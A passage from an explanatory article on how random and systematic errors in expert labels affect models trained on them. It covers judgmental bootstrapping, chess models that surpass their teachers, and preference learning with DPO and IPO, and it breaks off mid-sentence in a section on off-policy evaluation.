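If 20% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.2), a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A model that is always right scores 80%, only six points higher. A score well above 80% would be a bad sign, because the model could reach it only by predicting some of the labels' errors.

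The correction requires knowing how often the labels are wrong. A retest can at least show how high a score is possible. If an expert's flip rate on two-way decisions is f, and nothing in the records predicts the changes of mind, then the best possible match with the expert's single decisions lies between

1 − f and (1 + √(1 − 2f)) / 2

With a flip rate of 21%, a model can match at most 79% of a radiologist's readings if the radiologist in effect tosses a coin on some mammograms and is consistent on the rest, and at most 88% if the radiologist is a little unsure about all of them. A model that matches 79% may therefore be at its ceiling or nine percentage points below it.

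Collecting several labels for each test case also helps with random errors. The majority of three independent labels from the variable expert is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five is right 94%. The fixed expert would give the same wrong label again, so a developer needs evidence other than the expert's opinion to find those errors, such as the patient's later health or the known source of a fingerprint.

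### How much extra data do random errors cost?

Random errors don't stop a model from learning the right answer, but they make it need more examples. The cost follows from a short calculation. Take all the cases of some kind, and let q be the share for which the right answer is "yes". If a share e of the labels are wrong at random, whichever answer is right, then the share labelled "yes" is

s = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

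Rearranging gives

q = (s − e) / (1 − 2e)

A model estimates s from n labels, with a sampling error proportional to 1/√n. Converting that estimate into an estimate of q divides the error by 1 − 2e, which magnifies it. To offset the magnification, the model needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

| Share of labels wrong at random | Data needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
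| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

These figures are approximate because they assume that the right answer varies among cases that look alike. If the right answer is always the same, one perfect label would be enough, but it would take 13 labels from the variable expert for the majority to be right 99% of the time, or about 130 if the error rate were 40%. The labels can come from different cases, since a model pools cases that resemble each other.

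### When averaging fails

Random errors at a single rate below 50% move the proportion of "yes" labels for each kind of case towards 50% but never past it, so if "yes" is right for most cases of a kind, most of their labels will still be "yes". Errors that depend on the case can move the proportion past 50%.

Suppose a call screener never investigates needlessly but misses 30% of the calls that need investigating. In a group of calls with the same recorded features, 60% need an investigation. The screener investigates 70% of those, or 42% of the group, and closes the rest. A model that copies the most common decision would close every call in the group and be right for only 40%. If it were trained on perfect labels, it would investigate them all and be right for 60%. Real errors can be this lopsided. Fingerprint examiners wrongly excluded matching pairs far more often than they made false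 identifications.

Averaging also fails when a case has two possible answers and an expert picks the wrong one more than half the time. In the cue model of Litvinova and colleagues, an expert who samples five cues is still right 16% of the time when 70% of the cues point to the wrong answer. A model trained on many decisions about such cases would always be wrong, and more data would only make it more certain. When 70% of the cues point to the right answer, the expert is right 84% of the time and the model is always right. If 80% of the cases are of this second kind, the model is right on 80% of the caseload and the expert on 70%, but if only 40% are, the model is right on 40% and the expert on 43%.

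How often experts repeat an error gives some idea of whether averaging their decisions would remove it. Fingerprint examiners repeated fewer than a third of their false exclusions, so a model that followed their usual decision might avoid many of these errors. Radiologists' false alarms tended to recur, so averaging one radiologist's readings would probably leave many of them.

### Replacing experts with models of themselves

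Researchers tested this idea on managers and psychologists in the 1960s. Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, studied how companies schedule production and staffing. The usual approach was to derive a decision rule from the company's costs, but Bowman took the numbers in the rule from the managers' past decisions.

The theory behind this was that managers make good decisions on average but vary a lot from one occasion to the next, much like the variable expert. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, tested it at an electronics firm. When the manager had little information about future sales, a production plan based on the manager's average behaviour did considerably better than the plan the manager actually made. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, counted three studies in which models of this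 kind improved companies' production decisions. (Psychologists call the method bootstrapping, which has nothing to do with the statistical technique of the same name.)

#### Goldberg's psychologists

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) is the classic test. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used 11 personality-questionnaire scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the same scores, without using the patients' real diagnoses.

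Goldberg then checked both the ratings and the regressions against those diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person, though the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. Models built from a tenth of the cases still beat 72% of the psychologists on the rest, so the gain didn't come only from fitting the model to the same patients.

The lens model equation shows where the gain came from. It builds on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who described judgments and outcomes as two separate functions of the same cues:

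rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- Rₑ is how well the best linear formula can predict the outcomes from the cues.
- Rₛ is how well a linear formula can predict the judge's own judgments from the cues.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. It is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
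- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge makes good use of something that a linear formula misses, such as an unrecorded fact or an unusual combination of cues.

A model of the judge follows its formula exactly, so its Rₛ is 1 and the second term of the equation is zero. Its accuracy is therefore G × Rₑ.

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term of the equation is then 0.241 and the second is 0.046, and their sum roughly matches the observed 0.28. Perfect consistency raises the first term to 0.313. The model therefore gained 0.07 from consistency but lost more than half of that gain because it left out whatever the psychologist knew that a linear formula could not express.

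The psychologists lost more accuracy by weighting the scores badly. A formula with ideal weights would have reached 0.46 instead of 0.31. A model of the judge can't close that gap because it copies the judge's weights. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists produced a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical model, while a model of this average reached 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random variation, so modeling the average could improve accuracy only a little, and it still lost the second half of the equation.

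Rₛ is often called consistency, but it doesn't measure repeatability. A psychologist who always followed a curved rule would have an Rₛ below 1 and a flip rate of zero. Goldberg cites a decade of research in which linear formulas predicted judges about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed, which suggests that curved rules are uncommon. But the calculation for these 29 psychologists doesn't include a retest, so we can't tell from it how much of the unexplained part was random.

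#### Later tests

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that models of experts' judgments improve slightly on those judgments under almost any realistic conditions. If so, an organisation could safely use such a model even without outcomes to check it against, which is when the model is most useful.

Later reviews mostly agree. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.) On average, judgments correlated 0.55 with outcomes, and models of the judges correlated 0.64. The models had a larger advantage when outcomes were more predictable and judges less consistent, as the equation implies. Most of the tasks were laboratory experiments, often with only two or three cues, and the researchers calculated the models'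 accuracy from the equation without testing the models on new cases.

In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, because people rarely get such feedback at work. A linear model of the judge did better than the judge on 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts of −0.07 to 0.10. That interval includes zero, so replacing an expert with a model of that expert may make no difference to accuracy.

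Correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies raised the overall gain to 0.23, on a somewhat smaller set of tasks. It also reversed the comparison, so that experts gained more than novices. Since the answer changes with the method, we can't tell from these studies how much experts in particular would gain.

#### Random weights

*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) describes a more extreme experiment, which separates the effect of consistency from the effect of knowing the right weights. It used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had scored each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then used their own judgment to combine the scores into an overall rating. The researchers compared these ratings with the results of formulas that combined the same seven scores, some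 with random weights. The table shows how each overall rating correlated with supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' performance.

| How the seven scores were combined | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' judgment | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for every candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One set of random weights for all candidates | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
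| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Yu and Kuncel drew 10,000 sets of random weights and applied each set consistently. The random weights outperformed the psychologists 77% of the time at Company A and every time in both samples from Company B. Yu and Kuncel conclude that applying weights consistently matters more than choosing them well.

The random formulas benefited from having only positive weights, so every formula counted better leadership in a candidate's favour, and from using seven scores that the psychologists had produced. The comparison also pools 23 to 30 psychologists in each sample, so some of the damage may come from lasting differences between colleagues rather than from inconsistent individuals.

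### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Modern neural networks can show the same effect. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models to predict the next move in games from the chess website Lichess. They used only games by players rated up to 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The training data listed moves and results but did not include the board or the rules, and the models received no reward for playing well.

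A setting called temperature controls how strongly such a model favours its most probable move. At temperature T, the model picks each move with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability it learned. If it has learned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two moves, it picks the first 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 94% of the time at 0.5. At temperatures near zero, it picks the first move almost every time.

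At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Each model's rating comes from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, whose strength the researchers estimated to within about 50 points. That uncertainty is small compared with a gain of several hundred points.

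Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This makes sense if weak players move reasonably until they blunder and different players blunder in different ways, because the most common move in a position would then seldom be a blunder.

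Zhang and colleagues also prove when this can happen. If all the experts see the same mix of cases, the model's play at a temperature of 1 is an average of its teachers' play, so it can't beat the best of them. A low temperature helps only if the teachers' most common choices are better than the best teacher's own play. They show that this holds for a single expert who sometimes replaces the right answer with a random one, as the variable expert does. It can't hold for the fixed expert, who always makes the same choice on a given case, so the most common choice is no better than the expert's own play.

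The third model's failure may have a similar explanation. In positions that came up often, stronger players varied their moves less. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a noisier version of one rated 2000. This is only a plausible guess, because there were just three models and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle of the game.

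#### Experts with different mistakes

A model trained on a group of consistent experts can also outperform every one of them, provided that they make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on what simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. Each expert had a fixed set of true and false beliefs. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

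When there are more than two possible answers, experts can each be wrong more than half the time and the right answer can still be the most common one, as long as their wrong answers are scattered. For example, if 20 out of 100 experts name a person's true birthplace and the other 80 spread their answers evenly over 40 towns, the true birthplace gets 20 votes and each of the other towns gets two.

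Real experts' mistakes overlap more than this. Fingerprint examiners, for example, were more than twice as likely as usual to wrongly exclude a matching pair if another examiner had wrongly excluded the same pair. Abreu and colleagues accept that people often share misconceptions. They describe a second way for a model to surpass its teachers, which works if experts mostly handle the cases they are good at.

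Suppose one doctor is right on 90% of heart cases and 50% of lung cases, and another doctor is the reverse. Each would be right 70% of the time on an even mix. If the hospital sends three-quarters of each kind of case to the doctor who is better at it, 80% of the labels are right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5). A model that reproduces the labels at a temperature of 1 is then already more accurate than either doctor. For two experts, the researchers prove that this requires

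average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) > 0

Here rₐ and r_b are the two experts' success rates on a kind of case, and gₐ and g_b are the shares of those cases that each decides. In the hospital, the average is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The average would be zero if the hospital assigned cases at random.

Other systems outperform the experts they learn from by also practising. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), a program learned the video game BeamRider partly from an expert's demonstrations and partly by exploring the game. It scored several times as much as the expert, even when random moves replaced up to half of those in the demonstrations. The researchers tested this on only one game, and a hospital that can't let a program experiment on patients can't use the method.

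### Rare and unrecorded facts

Averaging can also remove decisions that were right. An expert may rightly depart from the usual decision because of a fact missing from the records, and a model that always makes the usual decision will get that case wrong. Psychologists call such facts broken-leg cues, after an example by Paul Meehl. A formula might correctly predict that someone goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knew the person had just broken a leg would ignore the prediction.

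Whether the model is still more accurate than the expert depends on how common such cases are. Suppose the usual decision is wrong in a share u of cases, and the expert notices these exceptions but errs at random on a share e of all cases. The model errs only on the exceptions, so it is more accurate whenever u is less than e. If 5% of cases are exceptions, the model makes 5 mistakes in 100 cases, while the variable expert, with a 20% error rate, makes 20.

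That comparison changes if missing an exception does, say, ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The model's five mistakes are all missed exceptions, so they do 50 units of harm. The expert makes 19 ordinary mistakes and misses one exception, which adds up to 29 units, so the expert is now the better choice despite being less accurate.

Evidence is mixed on how much useful knowledge models discard. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review, C, a measure of that knowledge, averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It also averaged 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 when researchers gave them the cues. The objection that models discard useful knowledge is therefore strongest for experienced people who gather their own information, as many experts do at work. Even so, models of the judges were more accurate on average than the judges themselves in every category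 the review compared.

Yu and Kuncel think that experts' special insight rarely makes up for their inconsistency. They argue that real exceptions are uncommon and that people tend to see them where there are none. The psychologists in their study did worse than equal weights, even though they may also have had candidates' CVs and personal impressions to draw on. The emergency doctors who assessed patients with internal bleeding also had extra information, and they made fewer correct decisions than a simple rule, although the rule missed more of the serious cases.

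An organisation can reduce the loss by recording the facts that lead its experts to make exceptions, so that a model can learn from them. But a model needs many records to learn from rare facts. If a fact appears in one case in 1,000, it would take about 13,000 records to collect 13 of the variable expert's decisions about such cases.

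## What do consistent or varying choices reveal about what an expert values?

If an expert always makes the same choice between two options, that shows which one they prefer, but not how strongly. Varying choices can also show how strongly, if the expert picks the worse option less often when the difference matters more. If the choices vary for another reason, such as a hidden difference between colleagues, methods that assume this pattern can give a badly wrong account of what the expert values.

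Inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning go further than imitation by estimating the goal behind an expert's decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from how someone acts. Preference learning infers it from choices between pairs of options, and companies use it to train chatbots on people's choices between answers. If the estimated goal is correct, a system could pursue it in situations the expert never faced.

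### From choice frequencies to values

Most of these methods use the same formula for the probability that someone chooses option a over option b:

P = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the values of the two options to the person choosing. The formula has several names. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and note that others know it as the Boltzmann-rational model. Rearranging it turns a choice frequency into a difference in value:

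u(a) − u(b) = log(P / (1 − P))

| How often the person chooses a | Flip rate | Implied value gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 48% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 32% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 18% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 2% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 6.9 |
| 100% | 0% | No finite value |

Near the bottom of the table, tiny differences in behaviour imply large differences in value. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the gap in value as going from 50% to about 91%.

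The units of the inferred values are arbitrary. The Boltzmann model multiplies every value by a constant, β, which describes how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random when β is zero, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always picking the better option. An 80/20 split fits either a value gap of 1.4 with a β of 1 or a gap of 14 with a β of 0.1. An analyst can therefore compare value gaps for one expert, but can't tell whether a colleague whose choices are more evenly split cares less about the difference or is less careful.

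If the formula is right, the gap is easier to estimate for an expert who flips more often. With n repeats of the same choice, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly √(2 / (n × flip rate)). After 100 repeats, the standard error is 0.25 for an expert who splits 80/20 and 1.0 for one who splits 99/1.

### What perfect consistency leaves out

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality*, using a simple example, that a perfect decision-maker's choices can reveal nothing about the size of a reward. One action earns a reward of 1, 2, 3 or some larger whole number, and the other earns nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so no number of observed choices would show how big the reward is. Someone who follows the Boltzmann formula with a β of 1 takes it 73% of the time if the reward is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. An analyst who knows β and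 sees enough choices can work out the reward exactly.

A developer who only wants to copy the expert's choice doesn't need to know the size of the reward, but it matters when circumstances change. Suppose a doctor always prescribes a drug that has no side effects, and the hospital then switches to a version that makes patients drowsy. Whether the doctor would still prescribe it depends on how much good they think it does, which the old prescriptions don't show.

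Identical choices don't prove that a preference is strong. Someone who chooses option a ten times out of ten might have only a 74% chance of choosing it each time, since that would still produce ten identical choices in about one set of ten out of 20. The value gap could be as small as 1.05, and the data put no upper limit on it.

The formula gives the wrong values for both the variable expert and the fixed expert. The variable expert picks the right answer 80% of the time in every case, which implies a value gap of 1.4 whether the patient has a sprained finger or a heart attack. The fixed expert always picks the wrong answer in a fifth of cases, so the formula implies an unlimited preference for the wrong answer in those cases. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) points out that Boltzmann models assume random errors and can't handle systematic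 ones. Even random errors reveal how strong a preference is only if they become rarer as the preference gets stronger.

### Decisions under uncertainty

A perfectly consistent expert can still reveal how they weigh one kind of mistake against another, as long as some of the cases are uncertain. Laidlaw and Russell use the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the cost of missing one. If the chance of a heart attack is q, the expected costs are

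- (1 − q) × c for treating the patient
- q × (1 − c) for not treating the patient

Treating does no more expected harm than not treating when q is at least c, so the best policy is to treat at or above a cutoff of c. If a doctor treats everyone with at least a 10% chance of a heart attack and nobody else, c is 0.1, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment. This doctor's policy is deterministic, so the flip rate is zero. We can infer c from where the doctor's decisions switch as the cases change.

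If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would treat the patients with heart attacks and nobody else, however they weighed a missed heart attack against an unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then recover that weighting from the doctors' decisions, even with unlimited data. Similarly, a decision about whether to quarantine a traveller reveals how an official weighs freedom against public health if the traveller has symptoms and no test result, but not if the traveller has a perfectly accurate negative test, because no official would quarantine that traveller.

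To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe this many decisions:

m = log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

Here p is the density of cases near the cutoff, which is 1 if the cases' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Estimating c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence would then take 185 decisions. If cases near the cutoff were a tenth as common, it would take about 1,850.

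The method can also work for doctors who ignore some of the evidence. If the analyst knows which facts a doctor uses, for example only blood pressure and heart rate, the same formula gives the number of decisions needed. If the analyst has to work out which facts the doctor uses, halving the margin of error can take about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

Laidlaw and Russell use a hypothetical doctor and tested no real experts. Their proofs assume the analyst knows how likely each outcome is in each case, which hospital records might not show. A doctor who overestimates the risk of a heart attack would treat more patients, and so could look like one who judges the risk correctly but is more afraid of missing a heart attack.

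### When mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues also simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including randomness, short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. The simulated people moved around small artificial worlds with 64 possible sets of rewards, and a program inferred the rewards from their behavior using an accurate model of how each person made decisions. For seven of the eight kinds, at least one degree of irrationality made the rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did, but extreme irrationality often made them harder to infer.

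A driving simulation shows how planning less far ahead can make a driver's values easier to infer. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and a program has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the program learned almost nothing (0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed, and the program learned 0.70 units from them, about half the maximum.

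These short-sighted drivers' choices were informative about their values because they depended on what the drivers wanted and weren't random. Mistakes can depend on what a person wants whether they are consistent or varying.

The program had to account for the kind of mistake people made. In one simulation, short-sighted people chose a small reward nearby because they couldn't see a larger one further away. A program that treated their choices as rational apart from random errors would infer that they valued the nearby reward nearly as much as the larger one. Similarly, if a doctor thinks only about the next few days, a model that treats their decisions as based on the whole year might infer that the doctor doesn't care about the patient's later health.

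Chan and colleagues found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality was sometimes worse than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether. Assuming the right kind but the wrong degree still often gave better results than assuming random errors. They tested only simulated people, whose true goals and biases they knew, so the results show what is possible but not how well the method would work on experts.

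### Unlimited rewards from one-sided preferences

The missing value in the last row of the table causes a practical problem when developers train language models. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, the developer uses the formula to fit a reward to each answer, and the model then learns to give answers with high rewards. To stop the model from drifting too far from its starting point, the developer maximises

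average reward − τ × KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/τ).

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that this penalty stops working when people always prefer the same answer. The formula can match a 100% preference only with an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs the penalty however large its weight τ is. The model then never gives the losing answer.

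A preference can also look unanimous just because the data are limited. This always happens when each pair has only one label. Even with three comparisons, an answer that people prefer 80% of the time will be favoured in all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

The danger is greatest with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a reward model provides some protection, because developers limit how closely it fits the data, which keeps its rewards finite.

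Their alternative, called IPO, replaces the log-odds with a plain win rate:

average win rate − τ × KL

An answer's win rate is the probability that people prefer it to another answer drawn from the comparison set. Because the win rate can't exceed 1, a unanimous preference no longer overwhelms the penalty. For a model that starts out equally likely to give either of two possible answers, the table shows the probability that it gives the preferred one after training.

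| How often people prefer the answer | Log-odds, τ = 1 | Log-odds, τ = 10 | Win rate, τ = 1 | Win rate, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

With log-odds and a τ of 10, when the share of people who prefer an answer rises from 99% to 100%, the model's probability of giving that answer rises from 61% to 100%. With win rates, the same change barely affects the probability. A developer who wants the model to follow people's preferences more closely can use a smaller τ. With a τ of 0.1, the win-rate version gives a unanimously preferred answer 99% of the time.

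Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the idea on toy problems with three or four possible answers, not on a language model. When one answer won all its comparisons, DPO eventually gave only that answer at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the starting point when the penalty was strong.

IPO may not solve the whole problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. If both answers fell from 10% to 1%, the ratio would be unchanged, but the model would have become much more likely to give answers that nobody had compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how the win rate also depends on which answers the developer chooses for comparison.

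### Hidden differences between people

All these calculations treat split decisions as one person's moderate preference, even when they come from consistent people who disagree. If three of ten doctors always treat a certain kind of patient and seven never do, the formula implies a mild preference against treatment (a gap of 0.85) that none of them has.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's data. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, although the students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

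Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants and the other 20% gain 20 units. Students gain an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 units. But 80% of the students' choices are against including the information, so the formula gives it a value of −1.4 compared with leaving it out.

When people compare many options, the fitted values rank each option by its average probability of beating the others, which voting theorists call a Borda count. This ranking matches the ranking by true average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Otherwise, the two rankings may differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the right ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

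The researchers propose estimating a range of values for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which chatbot answer was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. The model's average values explained 89% of the variation in value when it learned only from the helpfulness ratings and 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness ratings. When it learned from both kinds of ratings mixed together without labels, the figure fell to 53%.

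A developer can tell from such a drop that something is missing, but not what. Siththaranjan and colleagues count one person's random errors as hidden context too, so a low figure could come from raters who would change their own answers or from raters who consistently disagree with each other. Asking the same raters again would help separate the two.

### Hard cases and response times

An expert may also vary because a case is hard, even when the outcome matters enormously. Suppose a surgeon would gain 100 units of value from making the right decision and nothing from the wrong one. If the chance that an operation is right is q, the difference in expected value between operating and not operating is

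100 × q − 100 × (1 − q) = 100 × (2q − 1)

The difference in expected value between the two decisions is 98 when q is 99% and only 2 when q is 51%. A surgeon who varies on the second patient still cares what happens to that patient, but the two decisions look almost equally good. An analyst therefore can't tell how much is at stake without also knowing how uncertain the surgeon was. The radiologists who changed their readings of ambiguous mammograms may likewise have cared a great deal about getting them right.

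We can infer even the order of an expert's preferences wrongly from their choices if the variation in how they value the options is lopsided. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that someone may choose x over y more than half the time and still value y more on average. Suppose x seems better by 1 unit on 75% of occasions and worse by 5 units on the rest. The person would choose x three times out of four, but its average advantage would be 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5.

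They propose using response times to detect this, because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better. In the example, the choices of y would be unusually quick. If someone chooses x with a probability p above one half, the researchers prove that x has at least as high an average value as y if, for every time t,

share of y choices made by time t ≤ p/(1 − p) × share of x choices made by time t

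When p is 75%, the multiplier is 3. If the person makes 10% of their x choices within a second, they can make at most 30% of their y choices that fast. The test assumes that a larger difference in value always means a faster decision, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the noise.

Response times can indicate how strong a preference is even when everyone makes the same choice. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, offered 61 people an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Of the 44 who refused, those who took longer tended to be less averse to losses across the whole experiment (a correlation of 0.43). In another of their experiments with gambles, choices that people later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for choices they repeated.

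The participants were laboratory volunteers rather than experts at work, and their choices took only a few seconds. Konovalov and Krajbich acknowledge that a slow decision can also be a careful one. An expert might also take longer because a file is long, and the loan officers who spent longer on an application were less influenced by their previous decision. An organisation would therefore have to check why its own experts decide some cases slowly before using slow decisions to estimate what those experts value.

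### How stable are preference labels?

Recent studies of chatbot ratings give some support to the link between strength of preference and consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when participants had originally called one answer slightly better, they preferred the same answer three days later in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%). They did so in 34 of the other 46 comparisons (74%). If every change was a switch to the other answer and all the comparisons in a group were alike, the formula would imply value gaps of about 0.9 and 1.7. The difference is in the expected direction, but with only ten participants it could be due to chance.

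In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty online participants to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On 200 occasions, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but participants might still have made the same choice if they had seen both answers again.

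Wu also deliberately reversed some of the labels used to train two small reward models. Reversing 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for the other halved the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers. Accuracy, meaning how often the model ranked the preferred answer higher, changed much less. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points.

Random errors in recorded choices hide strong preferences more than weak ones. If 10% of labels are reversed at random, a 99% preference appears as 89%, and the implied gap in value between the two options, measured in log-odds, falls from 4.6 to 2.1. A 60% preference appears as 58%, and the gap falls only from 0.4 to 0.3. The same option still comes out ahead in both cases, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the distortion.

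Errors on close calls did more damage than errors on clear ones. The models lost nearly all of what they had learned when Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest differences in reward, but kept most of it when the 30% with the largest differences were reversed. Experts change their decisions mostly on close calls, but an expert who decides those cases at random would get only about half of them wrong, so the damage should be smaller than in Wu's experiment.

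Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should treat variation according to its cause. If someone prefers an answer in 75% of contexts because they weigh real advantages differently each time, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. It makes less sense if the person has no opinion, or if their choice depends on which answer came first. How developers handle variation can have large effects. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

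A consistency check would also miss annotators who reliably judge the wrong thing. If a developer asks which answer is more helpful, one annotator may always choose the more informative answer and another the more comforting one. Both could have a flip rate of zero, although at least one isn't judging what the developer had in mind.

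## Why is it hard to learn better actions from experts who always choose the same one?

Records show what happened after the action an expert took, but not what would have happened after a different one. If experts always choose the same action for some kind of case, nobody can tell from the records whether another action would work better. If they choose different actions for similar cases, comparing the outcomes can show which works better, as long as the differences in their choices are unrelated to unrecorded facts that also affect the outcome.

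A model can learn to imitate an expert from cases and decisions alone, but to find better actions it also needs outcomes, and each case records only the outcome of the action the expert chose. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of small loans. A lender that offered a customer one interest rate knows how much it made or lost on that loan, but not what would have happened at a lower rate.

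### Propensity and overlap

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 similar patients. Doctors gave some of them the standard treatment and the rest an alternative, and each patient either recovered (1) or didn't (0). If about half recover, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of the alternative's observed recovery rate is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of patients who received it.

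| Patients who received the alternative | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 | ±4 percentage points |
| 50 | 0.07 | ±14 percentage points |
| 0 | Undefined | No estimate |

If the alternative raised the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, the hospital would probably notice the improvement in the first row but could easily miss it in the second. Ten times as many records would solve this problem in the second row, because about 500 patients would then have received the alternative. In the third row, there would still be no patients who received it, even with ten times as many records.

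The propensity of an action is the probability that the recorded decision-makers choose it in a case with given recorded features. The alternative's propensity is 0.5 in the first row, 0.05 in the second and 0 in the third. The third row violates overlap, also called positivity, which is the condition that every action has some chance of being chosen in every kind of case.

### Estimating the value of a new policy

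Analysts can use propensities to estimate how well a new policy would have done without trying it out. They keep the cases in which the expert happened to take the action that the new policy would take, and give more weight to those in which that action was unusual. With n cases in total, the inverse-propensity estimate is

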